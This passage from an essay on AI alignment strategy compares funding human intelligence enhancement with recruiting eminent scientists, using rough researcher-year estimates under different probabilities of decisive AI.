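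Alignment research might benefit less than capabilities research from the same people. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once and combine the methods that work. According to Benson-Tilsen, progress in alignment often means discovering why a whole class of solutions would fail, and newcomers have to understand these failures before they can contribute. This makes the work harder to divide. Alignment may also depend more on qualities that a higher IQ does not provide. He adds that many moderately intelligent people would help capabilities research more than alignment, which would gain mainly from a few extremely able people. If so, the modest embryo selection that companies already sell is the least helpful form of enhancement for alignment.

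*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives several reasons to expect enhancement to reduce the danger overall. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. Building something harmful usually takes fewer new ideas than building something reliably good, so extra ability should help safety efforts more. A society with more human geniuses would also have less need for AGI to cure diseases. Finally, AI developers might recognize the danger themselves if they were more intelligent, or find it harder to ignore warnings from people plainly more able than they were.

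The argument about the present level of intelligence is weak, because the danger depends on which research speeds up first. His point about developers recognizing the danger has some support, since Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after helping to create the technology. But thousands of able people who know about the warnings still work on making AI more powerful.

In the worked comparison, 25 of the 2,500 children above 4 SDs chose alignment. If 5 percent of the 2,500 joined AI companies to build more powerful systems, 125 people would be doing that work. Recruiting carries a smaller risk, because even if all ten people who left the fellowship went into capabilities research, they would join thousands already doing it. But if a single genius could transform alignment, one could also speed up capabilities. Recruiters can still choose whom to approach and what work to pay for, while nobody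 should be able to choose an enhanced child's career.

### Are the strategies complements?

A commenter on *New cause area* called enhancement a "secondary strategy", a hedge in case AI takes longer than expected. On this view, recruiting is for the near term and enhancement is for a long pause.

Recruiters could keep hiring during a pause, which makes the division less neat. With a 2 percent yearly chance of decisive AI, the first group of recruits would complete 98 researcher-years, and a similar group hired in 2047 would add 65, for a total of 163. Enhancement would produce 213, only about 30 percent more. A long pause therefore makes enhancement worthwhile, but recruiting would still be useful.

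Funding both strategies may be easier than it seems, because enhancement needs stem cell biologists more than mathematicians, and alignment's largest funder already has too few people for its promising projects. Benson-Tilsen argues that the third person working to speed up enhancement would do more good than the 3,000th person working on AI safety. This is plausible only if enhancement can still produce researchers in time.

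Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, offers limited support for splitting money and people this way. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. People who can work on the problem now should focus on the earlier part of that period, while funders have more influence in the later part. This gives funders a reason to be patient, but not a reason to wait for enhanced children.

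Each strategy could also make the other more valuable. If eminent recruits helped persuade governments to slow AI down, and this lowered the yearly chance of decisive AI from 5 to 4 percent, enhancement would yield 91 researcher-years instead of 59. Enhancement would give advocates of a pause an answer to Benson-Tilsen's question about what humanity should do with the extra time.

But enhancement could also make recruiting harder. An eminent scientist who associates enhancement with eugenics might turn down an alignment fellowship from a sponsor that also funds it. If the acceptance rate fell from 10 to 8 percent, recruiting would lose 15 of its 73 researcher-years, assuming a 5 percent yearly chance of decisive AI. With a 10 percent chance, it would lose more than 9, which is more than the 7 that enhancement would add. Anyone who funds both therefore has good reason to keep them in separate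 institutions.
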